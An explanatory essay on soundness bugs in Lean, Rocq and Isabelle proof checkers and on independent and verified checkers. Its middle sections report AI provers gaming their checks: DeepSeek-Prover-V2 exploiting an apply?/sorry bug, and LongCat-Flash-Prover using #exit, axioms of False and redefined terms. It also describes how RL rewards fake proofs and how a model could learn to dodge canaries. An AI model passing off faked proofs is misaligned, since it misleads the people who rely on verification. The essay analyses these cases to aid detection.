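In an earlier search, in March 2026, Tristan Stérin, founder of the Busy Beaver Challenge, used Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model since superseded, to look for soundness bugs. With hints from experts, the search produced seven proofs of `False` in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel.

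This turned out to be only weak evidence that Lean's kernel was the more reliable of the two, because at least two of the bugs that OpenAI later found were probably already there. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* covers the equality bug and Lean's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* covers the extraction bug. Both are pages on the Lean Kernel Arena, a site that runs many checkers on the same test files, and both list version 4.28.0, from early 2026, among the affected releases. So Stérin's search most likely missed bugs that stronger models found five months later. A search that finds nothing is evidence only about the bugs that model could find with that much effort, and it goes out of date quickly as models improve.

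Because experts who know the system gave the model hints, the seven successes in March don't show that a model could have succeeded alone. However, someone attacking a proof checker could also get hints from public bug reports and the source code.

A plausible reason Rocq did worse is that its kernel accepts recursive functions directly and has to check that each one terminates. Without this check, a function that is declared to return a proof of `False` and only calls itself would count as a proof. The rules for deciding which recursive calls are safe are complicated, and Paulson attributes a number of Rocq's past soundness bugs to pattern matching with recursive functions. Lean translates recursive functions into recursors before they reach the kernel, so its kernel doesn't need a termination checker.

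### A circular definition in Isabelle/HOL

Isabelle has had soundness problems too, and exploiting the best-known one required neither a metaprogram nor any knowledge of the kernel's code. Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu analysed it in *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL* (2015).

Isabelle lets an author declare a constant first and define it later, with different definitions for different types. This lets the symbol + mean one thing for numbers and another for matrices. The danger is that definitions can be circular. If *a* is defined as "not *b*" and *b* as "*a*", then *a* equals its own negation. Isabelle therefore checked that no constant depended on itself through the definitions of other constants. But the check didn't follow dependencies through types, even though a constant can depend on a type and a type can depend on a constant.

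The example needs three steps:

1. Declare a truth value *c* without defining it yet.
2. Define a new type *T* whose elements correspond to the set {True, *c*}. Isabelle requires such a set to have at least one element, and this one contains True.
3. Define *c* to mean "*T* has two different elements":

$$c \;:\Longleftrightarrow\; \neg\,(\forall x\,y : T.\;\; x = y)$$

If *c* is true, the set is {True, True}, which has one element, so *c* is false. If *c* is false, the set is {True, False}, which has two elements, so *c* is true. Both cases lead to a contradiction.

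Isabelle's developers fixed this in the February 2016 release, about six months after the paper. The system now tracks dependencies through types as well as constants and rejects *c* as circular. Kunčar and Popescu also proved that this kind of check is enough. If definitions don't overlap and no chain of dependencies goes on forever, the definitions can't introduce a contradiction into higher-order logic.

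People disagreed about whether accepting a circular definition counted as a soundness bug. In August 2018 Paulson wrote, in a discussion titled *proof assistants and foundations of mathematics*, that a "sufficiently devious" user had introduced an elaborate circular definition and proved 1 = 0. He didn't consider this a soundness bug, because he thought users should take responsibility for their definitions. That is perhaps acceptable to a user who wrote the definitions herself, but it doesn't work for an AI-written development with thousands of auxiliary definitions. The reader checks only the definitions that the final statement depends on, and the circular one could be anywhere.

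Isabelle's developers have never claimed that its kernel is perfect. In a December 2016 message quoted by Ken Kubota, a participant on the Isabelle mailing list, Isabelle's main developer Makarius Wenzel wrote that no LCF-style prover had been completely correct at any time in the previous decades, and that anyone whose work depended on that assumption should rethink it. For a long time this hardly mattered in practice. When Schmalz (2012) asked the list whether any prover offered stronger guarantees than Isabelle/HOL, Paulson replied that he had never seen work spoilt by a soundness bug, although he had seen much spoilt by unrealistic models or wrong axioms. He was describing authors who wanted their theorems to be true, so his experience may not apply to an AI that exploits flaws in the checker.

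In July 2026 Paulson again acknowledged that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle, and added that a "new and monstrous" one might turn up the next day. He considers them few, but the AI searches described above examined Lean and Rocq, so comparing Isabelle with them isn't fair yet, especially since Lean's kernel also seemed sound in March.

### Whether Lean's kernel does too much

Two days after the Collatz fix, Paulson argued that the underlying mistake was putting so much into the kernel. Isabelle constructs types like `Tree` outside its kernel, so the same kind of bug there would have made a proof fail with an error message instead of producing a proof of `False`.

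The Lean bugs partly support him. The Collatz bug was in the code for nested inductive types, as was a smaller bug from the same summer that let an author choose a name that clashed with the kernel's auxiliary types. The equality bug became exploitable through the recursors the kernel generates. A kernel without inductive types couldn't have had any of these bugs. But the reference counter has nothing to do with Lean's logic, and Isabelle also runs on a runtime that manages memory. The circular definition in Isabelle also shows that a small set of inference rules isn't enough if the code that admits new definitions is wrong.

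Paulson also objects to storing proof terms so that a second program can check them. He wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel missed, and that in the Collatz case nanoda had failed too. He compared proof terms to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere in case of a breakdown. When the car breaks down, the spare doesn't work either, and towing it caused the breakdown. He means that only systems with proof terms seem to need such large kernels.

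Later events have weakened Paulson's point about independent checkers. Nanoda rejected the exploits for the first batch of OpenAI's bugs and both exploits for the equality bug. Paulson could fairly answer that the people running these tests already knew the proofs were bad. There still seems to be no case of an independent checker correcting someone who believed a false theorem. But the Collatz proof would have been such a case, or close to one, if Kumar had run a version of nanoda that was one week newer.

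De Moura's reply is mostly about hostile authors. He considers suggestions to prevent the Collatz attack by restricting metaprograms misguided, because an attacker can also bypass Lean's elaborator by writing a compiled file directly or altering the computer's memory. The kernel has to reject bad declarations by itself, in a separate process. Proof terms make this possible because they are data that one process can write and another can read. An Isabelle theorem normally exists only inside the running program that derived it, and that program has also been running the author's ML code. Separate checking is therefore an advantage of Lean's design when the author isn't trusted, and Paulson's essay doesn't address it.

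The other defence of a larger kernel is that it can do computation. In Lean and Rocq, the kernel can evaluate a function, so a step in a proof can consist of running a program and checking that it returns the right answer. Georges Gonthier's 2005 proof of the four colour theorem in Rocq, then called Coq, uses this to check hundreds of map configurations. The proof would be enormous if every step of the calculation had to be a separate inference. People who write verified software in Rocq also like their proofs to contain algorithms they can run, which are hard to get from a construction that only shows that a suitable set exists.

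HOL Light's kernel has no evaluator, so the Kepler project had to do its numerical work through inference rules, and checking the inequalities took about 5,000 hours of processor time. Isabelle users who don't want to wait often use the `eval` method, which keeps the kernel small but makes the theorem depend on a compiler, a much bigger program than Lean's evaluator. Even with a small kernel, a proof that needs heavy computation must either be slow or rely on a larger trusted base.

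For inductive types Paulson has the better argument, because constructing them outside the kernel is a lot of work for implementers but burdens users comparatively little. He calls the work "like breaking rocks", and he assumes that dependent type theories aren't expressive enough to derive things like recursion from a smaller base, though he isn't sure why. Even if he is right, there are intermediate options. Lean already translates recursive functions outside its kernel, and one proposal on the community's chat site is to do the same with the auxiliary types for nested declarations, so that the kernel only checks the result.

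Lean's developers have moved partly in this direction while keeping proof terms. By October 2026, Arthur Adjedj was working through a plan to renovate the official kernel and was also writing simpler kernels. De Moura says it should be easier to confirm that the simpler kernels implement the right rules.

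## Whether AI provers exploit errors in the checker

In most of the kernel exploits of 2026, somebody had asked an AI model to look for bugs. These cases show what a model can do on request, but not that a model told only to prove a theorem will exploit a bug when it gets stuck. Doing so would be reward hacking, which means earning a score without doing the task the score is supposed to measure.

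How serious an exploit is also depends on where the flaw is. Companies train and test provers with a script that runs Lean on the model's output and decides whether the attempt counts. If the script is poorly written, a model can get a fake proof past it even though Lean works correctly. A bug in the software around the kernel, such as the part that reports errors, is more serious because careful people rely on that software too. An error in the kernel is worse still, because even comparator can then accept a fake proof.

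AI provers told only to prove theorems have cheated weak proof-checking scripts, and at least one has benefited from a bug in the software around Lean's kernel. No prover is publicly known to have exploited the kernel itself.

### DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and the missing theorem

In April 2025 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in two sizes, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. DeepSeek reported that it had solved 49 problems in PutnamBench, a Lean collection of problems from an American undergraduate competition, far more than any earlier system. An appendix to the report included two of the smaller model's proofs. The next day, Wang Jingting pointed out in *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a Zulip thread started by Jiang (2025), that neither seemed to prove anything.

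One of the two problems is to prove that if an *n* × *n* matrix has orthogonal rows and every entry is 1 or −1, then any *a* × *b* block containing only 1s satisfies *ab* ≤ *n*. The model's proof never uses the orthogonality. At the decisive step it calls `apply?`, a tactic people use while writing a proof to search the library for a lemma that fits the goal. `apply?` prints suggestions, and if none of them finishes the goal, it fills the gap with `sorry`.

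Lean normally warns about this. A participant in the thread reduced the way around the warning to a few lines, roughly these:

```lean
theorem error_demo (n k : ℕ) : k ≤ n := by
  calc
    k ≤ Cardinal.toNat n := by apply?
    _ = n := by simp
```

The theorem is absurd, since it puts every natural number below every other. `Cardinal.toNat` turns a cardinal, the size of a possibly infinite set, into a natural number. Every cardinal belongs to one of Lean's type levels, and nothing in this proof determines which. Ammanamanchi and colleagues and the people in the thread worked out what happened in Lean 4.9, the version that DeepSeek used:

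1. `apply?` inserted a special `sorry` meant for errors that Lean has already reported, but it hadn't reported one.
2. Lean then ran into the undetermined level and stopped before it sent the theorem to the kernel.
3. The special `sorry` suppressed the error message about the level. The usual warning about `sorry` didn't appear either, because Lean never got as far as adding the theorem.

The build therefore finished without an error or a warning, and also without a theorem.

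*DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (Rute, 2025) lists which checks would have caught this bug. Building the project wouldn't have, and neither would `lean4checker`, because it had no theorem to replay. `#print axioms` would have caught it more or less by accident, by reporting that the theorem didn't exist. Ammanamanchi and colleagues doubt that Comparator, a later tool, deals with bugs of this kind, but it should, because it has to find the named theorem in the exported proof.

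Rute at first called the problem a soundness bug. The mathematician Patrick Massot objected that the term refers to errors in the kernel, and that DeepSeek was mainly at fault because its script never confirmed that the kernel had accepted anything. Massot was right about the term, but the missing warning about `sorry` would also have misled a person, since the editor didn't show it either.

Only three proofs are known to have relied on the bug, the two in the appendix and one for miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems. Only one of the 439 miniF2F proofs that DeepSeek released contains `apply?`, and it belongs to the validation half, so it doesn't affect the reported score of 88.9% on the test half.

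It is harder to tell whether the model had learned the trick. Thomas Zhu, who did much of the investigation, first thought the combination of `apply?` and an undetermined level was a coincidence. He changed his mind because the small model kept using `Cardinal.toNat` for no apparent reason. DeepSeek's report had described this as a skill that the small model discovered during training. *LeanTree* (2025), a paper on proof search, suggests that the small model beat the large one on some problems because it had learned to exploit `apply?` and the large one hadn't.

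Even so, the model may not have cheated deliberately. Nobody outside DeepSeek had seen its reasoning. GasStationManager (2025) concluded in *A more robust RL pipeline?* that the `apply?` line in the miniF2F proof was a failed attempt to prove a true statement, the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. But the model had mistyped the inequality. Zhu noticed that its exponent 1/*m* uses whole-number division, which gives 0 for every *m* above 1. This turns the statement into the false claim that the average of any *m* non-negative numbers is at least 1. That line had no valid proof, but a model that had misread its own formula would not have detected this.

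### Why training selects for fake proofs

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at each problem, and the training procedure makes the successful ones more likely. Let π(*y*) be the probability that the model writes the attempt *y*, and let *R*(*y*) be 1 if the checker accepts *y* and 0 if it doesn't. In its simplest form, the method adjusts the model in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\,R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\,\big],$$

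so every accepted attempt pushes up its own probability. The formula contains the checker's verdict but not the validity of the proof, and an accepted fake therefore counts exactly as much as a real proof.

Suppose that on a hard problem the model finds a real proof once in 1,000 attempts and a trick that fools the checker once in 100. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 11 are rewarded, and 10 of those are fakes. Training on these rewards makes the trick more common, so it accounts for an even larger share of the rewards in the next round. This can happen even if the model has no concept of cheating. The effect is strongest on problems that are too hard for the model, because it finds no real proofs there that could be rewarded instead.

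This also suggests why the first cheats were simple. Training can only reinforce what the model has already written at least once. `apply?` is an ordinary Lean command, so a model will write it sooner or later. The Collatz exploit needed one particular malformed declaration, which a model would practically never produce by chance. But a model that can read the kernel's source code doesn't depend on chance, and by the summer of 2026 models were finding kernel bugs when people asked them to. If such a model tried an exploit even once during training and it worked, the same formula would reinforce it.

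GasStationManager, who also wrote SafeVerify, pointed out that this kind of training rewards a model for breaking the checker without alerting anyone. One remedy is to mix false statements, called canaries, into the training problems. If the checker accepts a proof of one, the checker has a flaw. The trainers could also include a statement and its negation and see whether the model "proves" both. But trainers who discard every model caught this way may end up with one that has learned to avoid the canaries. Rute added that a language model may not attempt an obviously false statement, so the canaries have to be plausible.

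GasStationManager also had other models read the proofs. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, both since superseded, each identified the `apply?` line as a gap, but they rejected a valid proof of a different problem because they couldn't follow its tactics.

### LongCat-Flash-Prover during training

Wang, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, saw this happen while training a prover with 560 billion parameters for the Chinese company Meituan. Around the 80th training step, the share of problems it appeared to solve rose sharply.

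Their script had tested only two things: that the file compiled, and that the target theorem still appeared in it unchanged. The model could edit everything else. Wang and colleagues found nine ways in which it took advantage of this, among them:

- writing `#exit` above the theorem, so that Lean stops reading before it gets there;
- declaring `False` as an axiom and deriving the theorem from it;
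- adding a contradictory assumption that applies to the whole file;
- redefining a term that the theorem uses, so that the same words mean something easier.

None of these requires a bug in Lean. Comparator should catch all four, because in each case the theorem is missing, uses a forbidden axiom, or no longer matches the trusted statement.

Wang and colleagues then wrote a parser that compares the structure of the submitted code with the original problem, made it part of the reward, and resumed training from step 80. To measure the difference, they gave 1,024 training problems to both the cheating model and the retrained one:

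| Proofs that pass | Old reward (step 100) | Repaired reward (step 96) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compilation | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| and the check on the target theorem | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| and the new parser | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

Under the old script the cheating model looked nearly perfect, but the parser rejected 713 of its 999 apparent successes. The retrained model scored lower under the old script but produced many more proofs that passed the parser. So the cheating had also held back the model's ability to find real proofs, presumably because it gained little from finding them.

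The repair was incomplete, since the parser still rejected 203 of the retrained model's 702 apparent successes (29%). Some of these could be legitimate proofs that broke a strict rule. The parser also checks only a file's text, so it could miss tricks it wasn't written to detect. These counts don't include results from replaying the proofs through the kernel or listing their axioms.

### An audit of tree search

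A model can keep such a habit after its training is over. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, tested a method that splits a problem into smaller goals, has the model attempt each one, and spends more attempts on the branches that do well. They compared this tree search with simply asking for complete proofs. They didn't train the models any further, and they ran `#print axioms` on every proof that compiled. Here are the results for the small DeepSeek model on the 659 problems of PutnamBench:

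| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after | Removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete proofs | 32 | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| Complete proofs | 128 | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 11 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 19 |

All the removed proofs depended on `sorry`. Without tree search, four times as many attempts produced one more real solution and four more fakes. Tree search produced more fakes but also more real proofs. With 128 attempts, the share of fakes was almost the same for both methods (44% and 43%). Vamshi and Yang don't attribute the fakes to tree search, and these numbers support them. When a weak check decides which proofs are kept, more attempts will yield more fakes.

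The other two models tested, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B, produced no such proof, and neither did DeepSeek's model on three other benchmarks. This suggests that DeepSeek's model picked up a habit in training that works on one type of problem.

Vamshi and Yang attribute the fakes to the 2025 bug, which DeepSeek's report by then described as an exploit, but the cause was most likely another weak checking script and not a bug in Lean. People in Jiang's thread had found that Lean 4.15, the version Vamshi and Yang used, does warn about DeepSeek's bad proofs, and that the server software the pair later used marked one of those proofs as incomplete. The example that Vamshi and Yang print doesn't contain the trick with the undetermined level. It tries several tactics and falls back on `apply?` when they fail. They describe their standard check as a scan of the source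 for the word `sorry`, which a proof with `apply?` passes.

### How common cheating is

Audits of published proofs have found few problems. In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu examined 635 released miniF2F proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina's prover and found no `sorry` and no extra axioms except those for compiled calculations. Either their sample left out DeepSeek's one known bad proof or the audit missed it. GasStationManager ran SafeVerify on Kimina's miniF2F solutions, and only 11 failed, all of which used `native_decide`. In the example he looked into, `native_decide` was just counting the elements of a small set. Rute wrote on Lean Zulip in December 2025 that AI systems had rarely exploited Lean's quirks so far.

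Companies choose which proofs to publish and have an incentive to remove the bad ones first. Outsiders learned about LongCat-Flash-Prover's cheating only because its developers wrote about it. So although the published record is decent evidence about finished provers, it is poor evidence about what happens during training.

### De Moura and Breitner

In March 2026 de Moura said that AI companies' systems sometimes try to cheat by exploiting implementation bugs. On 3 December, in *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) called the concern that agents might exploit a checker bug instead of writing the proof "theoretical". He said he had never seen an agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to, only "publicity stunts" in which a person made it look as if the agent was being sneaky.

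The two statements conflict less than they appear to. De Moura's is about attempts, which may fail, and "implementation bugs" is broad enough to include a bug like the one in `apply?`. Breitner is reporting what he has seen himself, and he means bugs in the kernel and the other checkers. He also talks about agents, which usually means systems that work on a task over many steps, whereas DeepSeek's model wrote its proofs in one go. Taken literally, Breitner's claim is still too broad, because the `apply?` bug was in Lean and DeepSeek's model exploited it without being asked to. The public evidence supports his claim if it is only about the kernel.

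The Collatz "disproof" doesn't count against him. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026), a LessWrong post by two authors listed as Max and Thomas, Kumar found the bug and used it in the launch of his company. Stérin's search and the Trail of Bits code review don't count either, because people had told the models to look for errors. It is less clear whether the bugs OpenAI reported in August count. Max thinks OpenAI's models may have come across some of them while cheating in training, rather than in a deliberate search. He offers no evidence for this, but OpenAI could settle it by publishing the instructions its models were given.

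Max and Thomas have also bet $256 on a related question. Max wins if, within a year, someone posts an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it on Zulip, and a flaw in it goes unnoticed for at least 48 hours. Both men expect AI systems to cheat. Max points out that reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat, and that agents have recently broken out of test environments. Thomas, who writes Lean metaprograms for the Mathlib Initiative, is betting that experts would notice the flaw in time. They can inspect a proof export in many ways, and an exploit that gets past the kernel tends to fail elsewhere, as the Collatz declaration does in Lean's elaborator. He is more worried about a small exploit hidden in an enormous proof.

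The bet won't settle the disagreement between de Moura and Breitner, because Max would also win if the theorem were subtly misstated, which may be an honest mistake, or if a person had told the AI to cheat.

Researchers could test directly whether AI provers exploit checker errors. They could install Lean 4.32.1, which still has the Collatz bug, give a strong agent the kernel's source code, and ask it to prove plausible but false statements, without mentioning bugs. A single exploit of the kernel, published with the complete instructions and transcript, would refute Breitner's view that the concern is theoretical. If thousands of runs produced none, that would support his view for that model, but not for models trained against a flawed checker. For those models, the best evidence would come from the AI companies, if they used a separately written checker to recheck every proof that earned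 a reward during training and published how many failed.

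## Checking a proof with independent and verified checkers

Independent checkers such as nanoda read a proof export, a text file that a tool called `lean4export` writes once Lean has compiled the project. If they read Lean source files instead, they would have to run the author's tactics and other metaprograms.

### What is in an export

In an export, every part of every expression has its own numbered entry, and later entries refer to earlier ones by number. Here is a simplified version of the theorem `double 2 = 4`:

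```text
1   constant Nat
2   constant double
3   number 2
4   apply 2 to 3      (double 2)
5   number 4
6   constant Eq
7   apply 6 to 1
8   apply 7 to 4
9   apply 8 to 5      (double 2 = 4)
10  constant Eq.refl
11  apply 10 to 1
12  apply 11 to 4     (the proof term)
theorem double_two: statement 9, proof 12
```

A real export also contains everything the theorem depends on, down to the definition of the natural numbers. In *Lean Kernel Arena* (Breitner, 2026), a thread on the Lean community's chat site, James Hanson gives the example of *n* + (*m* + 1) = (*n* + *m*) + 1. Its proof in Lean is essentially the one word `rfl`, but its export is 572 lines long.

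The file contains no tactics, notation or metaprograms. A checker rebuilds the expressions and applies the typing rules to each declaration in turn. It evaluates functions such as `double` only by rewriting expressions according to its own rules. The author therefore has no code running that could turn off a check or delete files.

The auditor doesn't have to trust whoever made the export. Making the export requires compiling the author's code, and hostile code could tamper with the output at that point. But if a tampered file passes the check, it still contains a valid proof of whatever statement is in it. The tampering could only have replaced the theorem with a different one, so the auditor needs to compare the exported statement with a trusted copy, as comparator does.

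An export can still contain an attack on the checker, as the Collatz proof did. A mistake in the checker's parser could also change the meaning of a theorem. Exports also record some of the official kernel's results, such as the computation rules for recursors, and a checker that copies these without recomputing them trusts the file's author. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes a program that recomputes them.

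### nanoda and lean4lean

Nanoda takes about half as long as the official kernel to check Mathlib. Bailey says this is because Nanoda only does checking, so it can use simpler data structures and memory management.

Mario Carneiro wrote lean4lean in Lean so that people could prove theorems in Lean about the checker. It does the same things in the same order as the official C++ kernel, and even shares its data structure for expressions. Carneiro reports that most of the bugs he found while working on lean4lean were in the official kernel too. The similarity suits his purposes, because a proof that lean4lean is correct would also be strong evidence that the official kernel is correct. But it makes lean4lean a weaker independent check, as the Collatz bug in its ported code for inductive types showed.

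Lean4lean adds a few checks of its own. The kernel has fast built-in arithmetic, which is only valid if functions such as addition have their usual definitions. Lean4lean checks that they do, while the official kernel doesn't. Carneiro calls this omission technically unsound, although an attacker could exploit it only by replacing Lean's most basic file, which Lean doesn't support.

### How the Arena tests checkers

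Breitner opened the Lean Kernel Arena in January 2026. It had five checkers in February and now has 36, counting different versions of the same program separately. The checkers are written in languages that include Haskell, COBOL and the typesetting language TeX.

According to the Lean Kernel Arena, its test suite contains 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones and 30 corner cases where either answer is acceptable. A checker may accept a file, reject it, or decline to judge it. The site ranks checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid ones they reject, and then by speed. The invalid proofs are needed because a program that accepted everything would get a perfect score on the valid ones. Some tests come in pairs, such as a correct calculation with large numbers and a similar one with an error. Others reproduce known kernel bugs, including two of those that OpenAI's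 models found in August.

| Checker | Language | Invalid proofs rejected (of 97) | Valid proofs accepted (of 150) | Time for Mathlib |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official kernel | C++ | 97 | 150 | 33.7 min |
| nanoda | Rust | 97 | 148 (2 declined) | 16.0 min |
| lean4lean | Lean | 97 | 143 (7 rejected) | 40.3 min |
| con-leche | Lean | 94 (3 declined) | 144 (6 declined) | 17.0 min |
| con-ron | Rust | 94 (3 declined) | 144 (6 declined) | 9.6 min |

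The times are processor times calculated from the number of instructions. The last two checkers are verified, meaning each has a formal proof that it accepts only valid proofs.

Nanoda's perfect score on invalid proofs may slightly overstate its performance. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* explains that the site counts crashes as rejections because it can't distinguish the two. Lean4lean's seven mistakes are less worrying than accepting a false theorem would be, but someone has to investigate each one. One likely cause is that its checks on built-in definitions are tied to a particular version of Lean, as Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* notes.

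On its first day, the Arena showed that nanoda accepted "theorems" whose statements weren't propositions. Nobody could derive `False` from this, but the official kernel rejects such theorems, and Bailey added the missing check within the hour. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes a checker written in Vow, a new programming language for AI agents, as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but the checker accepts two of the Arena's invalid proofs.

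### How much a second checker helps

Suppose two checkers each have a 1% chance of accepting a particular bad proof. If they fail independently, the chance that both accept it is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each checker's failures come from a flaw that all the checkers share. Let *s* be the probability of failing because of the shared flaw, here 0.001, and let *r* be the probability that a checker fails for its own reasons when the shared flaw doesn't apply, here about 0.009. The chance that all *k* checkers fail is

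$$P_k = s + (1-s)\,r^k .$$

| Number of checkers | Independent failures | One tenth shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |

If the checkers have even this much in common, a second one helps about a tenth as much as it seems to, and a third hardly helps.

Checkers can share a flaw because somebody copied code, as with lean4lean, or because two programmers misunderstood the same rule, as probably happened with the August bug that affected both the official kernel and nanoda. Such misunderstandings are hard to avoid because Lean's rules have no authoritative specification. Breitner said in January that there was little to consult apart from the official kernel's behaviour, so people writing a new checker tend to study that kernel.

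The Arena's results suggest that shared errors are common. Nine of the 36 checkers accept at least one invalid proof, and they make 29 such mistakes in total. Six of the nine accept the same file, a test of the recursor rules for nested inductive types. These six include two pairs of related programs, which presumably share code, but the other two have no obvious connection. If the errors were independent, six of 29 mistakes spread over 97 tests would almost never fall on the same test.

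The calculation also assumes that bad proofs turn up at random. A hostile author can put a different trick for each checker into one file, as happened in the Collatz case. The relevant probability is then the chance that every checker has an exploitable bug, which was far above 1 in 10,000 in the summer of 2026.

### From tests to proofs

The claim that a checker never accepts a proof of `False` covers infinitely many possible files, so no number of passed tests can establish it, though a single bad file can refute it. Kang and Kim (2026) argue in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* that, for software security in general, only a proof can show that a program has no exploit, and that such a proof moves the remaining risk elsewhere.

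Breitner first tried something less ambitious. On 30 July, two days after the Collatz fix, he asked Claude to modify nanoda to justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. He calls this a verifying checker, as opposed to a verified one. Each run would show that one particular proof was sound, but not that the checker was sound in general.

The idea is to give every Lean expression *e* a meaning [*e*], which is a set. A type becomes a set, and the values of the type become its elements. In the usual model, a true proposition is a set with one element and a false one is the empty set. Whenever the checker concluded that *e* has type *t*, it also had to prove that

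$$[e] \in [t],$$

and whenever it simplified *e* to *e′*, it had to prove that [*e*] = [*e′*]. A small kernel for set theory, built on the LCF design that Isabelle uses, checked these facts. If the checker had ever accepted a proof of `False`, it would have needed an element of the empty set, and the set-theory kernel would have stopped it.

After a few weeks this worked on a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow for practical use, partly because the checker had to carry a second, set-theoretic version of every statement. It also had to do extra work to apply functions. Lean's typing rules guarantee that if `f a` makes sense, then `a` is a value that `f` accepts. In set theory, applying a function outside its domain can still give a result in the right set. The checker therefore couldn't infer from the result that the input was valid, and had to check the types again before each such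 step. Breitner called this extra work the "certification tax" and gave up on the approach.

### con-leche and con-ron

A verified checker doesn't need to produce a justification on every run, because somebody has already proved, for all possible input files, that if the checker accepts a file, then every theorem in it is true. In terms of sets, this means that for every accepted theorem *P* with proof *p*, [*p*] is an element of [*P*]. Breitner's con-leche is a verified checker written in Lean, and it checks Mathlib in half the time the official kernel takes.

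Inductive types are the hardest part of Lean to model in this way, because users can declare new ones in endless variety. Breitner's work on a checker he abandoned produced a tool for this, `lean-inductive-models`, which he describes as a crucial step towards con-leche. The tool rebuilds any inductive type from the same five basic types: equality, quotients, a type with one element, dependent pairs, and the natural numbers. One could represent a list, for example, as a length paired with a function that gives the entry at each position. The tool also produces ordinary Lean proofs that the rebuilt type has the right constructors and that recursion on it gives the right results. A verified checker that uses this construction needs set-theoretic meanings for only those five types instead of for every type a user might declare.

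This is close to the "honest toil" that Paulson assumed was impossible in dependent type theories. However, in the official kernel, recursion on a tree computes automatically, so the two sides of a recursion equation are equal by definition. For the rebuilt type, the equation is a theorem that proofs have to cite. Existing Lean proofs rely on the automatic version, and some would fail if the official kernel switched to the rebuilt types. Set theory has only one kind of equality, so there a proven equation is enough to justify the kernel's computation rule.

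The proof of soundness also needs a strong enough set theory. Lean's types come in infinitely many levels, and each level needs a set that is closed under Lean's operations on the types in it. Inaccessible cardinals provide such sets, which is why Carneiro's consistency proof assumed them. A guarantee that covers all of Lean needs an assumption of about the same strength.

Con-leche has a counterpart in Rust, con-ron, which checks Mathlib in a little over half the time. Both come with a formal proof, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities' announcement of the checkers' first major use. Neither gives a wrong answer in the Arena, but both decline nine files, including the large Lean development behind Cedar, a language for access rules. Declining a file is safe, though its auditor must then rely on unverified checkers.

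### lean4lean's own proof

Carneiro began to verify lean4lean years before con-leche existed. He plans to show first that the program follows Lean's typing rules, and then that the rules are consistent. In the published version, he has proved the main functions correct for a fixed collection of earlier definitions. The proof doesn't yet cover inductive types, projections, or adding new declarations. Most of the soundness bugs of 2026 were in those parts of the various kernels.

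The work also found an error in his earlier proof that an expression can't have two essentially different types. One of the lemmas was wrong, so the claim is now a conjecture. His correctness proof for the checker depends on it, but the consistency of Lean doesn't. Breitner mentions rumours in December that AI has finished the theoretical part, although nobody has published the result.

The verification exposed a soundness bug before it was finished. Each Lean expression stores a number that shows whether it contains unbound variables, and the kernel uses it to skip work. Carneiro needed to prove that this number is always right, but he couldn't, because it had a limited number of bits and could overflow. When it did, Lean printed an error message and continued with 0, which means "no unbound variables". He worked backwards from the failed proof to an expression nested about 16 million levels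 deep, which ordinary tests would hardly ever include. The kernel wrongly treated this expression as having no unbound variables, which let him derive that two different levels of types were equal. Lean now crashes if the number overflows, which prevents the exploit, but Carneiro's proof still assumes something about the number that is strictly speaking false.

### Verified checkers for higher-order logic

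In 2021, Tobias Nipkow and Simon Roßkopf published a verified checker for the proof terms that Isabelle can record on request. They formalised Isabelle's metalogic, the small logic in which HOL and Isabelle's other logics are defined, and proved in Isabelle that their checker accepts a proof term only if the metalogic allows the derivation. They ran it on theories from several logics but describe it as inefficient. Their theorem covers whether a proof follows the rules of inference from given axioms. Isabelle stores definitions as axioms, so a separate check must rule out circular definitions like the one found in 2015.

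Candle, which Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen, Ramana Kumar and Thomas Sewell presented in 2022, is a verified version of the whole HOL Light system. It runs on CakeML, a dialect of ML whose compiler is also proved correct. The final theorem, proved in the related system HOL4, therefore shows that every fact the running machine code exports is valid in higher-order logic. This goes further than con-leche, which relies on Lean's unverified compiler. Candle's logic is also easier to justify, since ZFC proves that higher-order logic is consistent without assuming any inaccessible cardinals.

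### What Gödel's second theorem rules out

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system containing basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. If someone proved in Lean, without further assumptions, that a checker accepts every valid Lean proof and never accepts a proof of `False`, they would have proved Lean's consistency in Lean, which is impossible unless Lean is inconsistent. So a soundness theorem proved in Lean must either assume something that Lean can't prove, such as the existence of enough inaccessible cardinals, or apply to a checker that handles only part of Lean.

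In 2006, John Harrison proved in HOL Light that its logic is consistent without the axiom of infinity and, after adding a stronger axiom, that the full logic is consistent. Lean can similarly prove the consistency of any fragment of itself with a fixed number of type levels, though Gödel's theorem prevents it from proving this for all the fragments at once. Any one proof of `False` would use only finitely many levels, so it would fall within a fragment that Lean can prove consistent.

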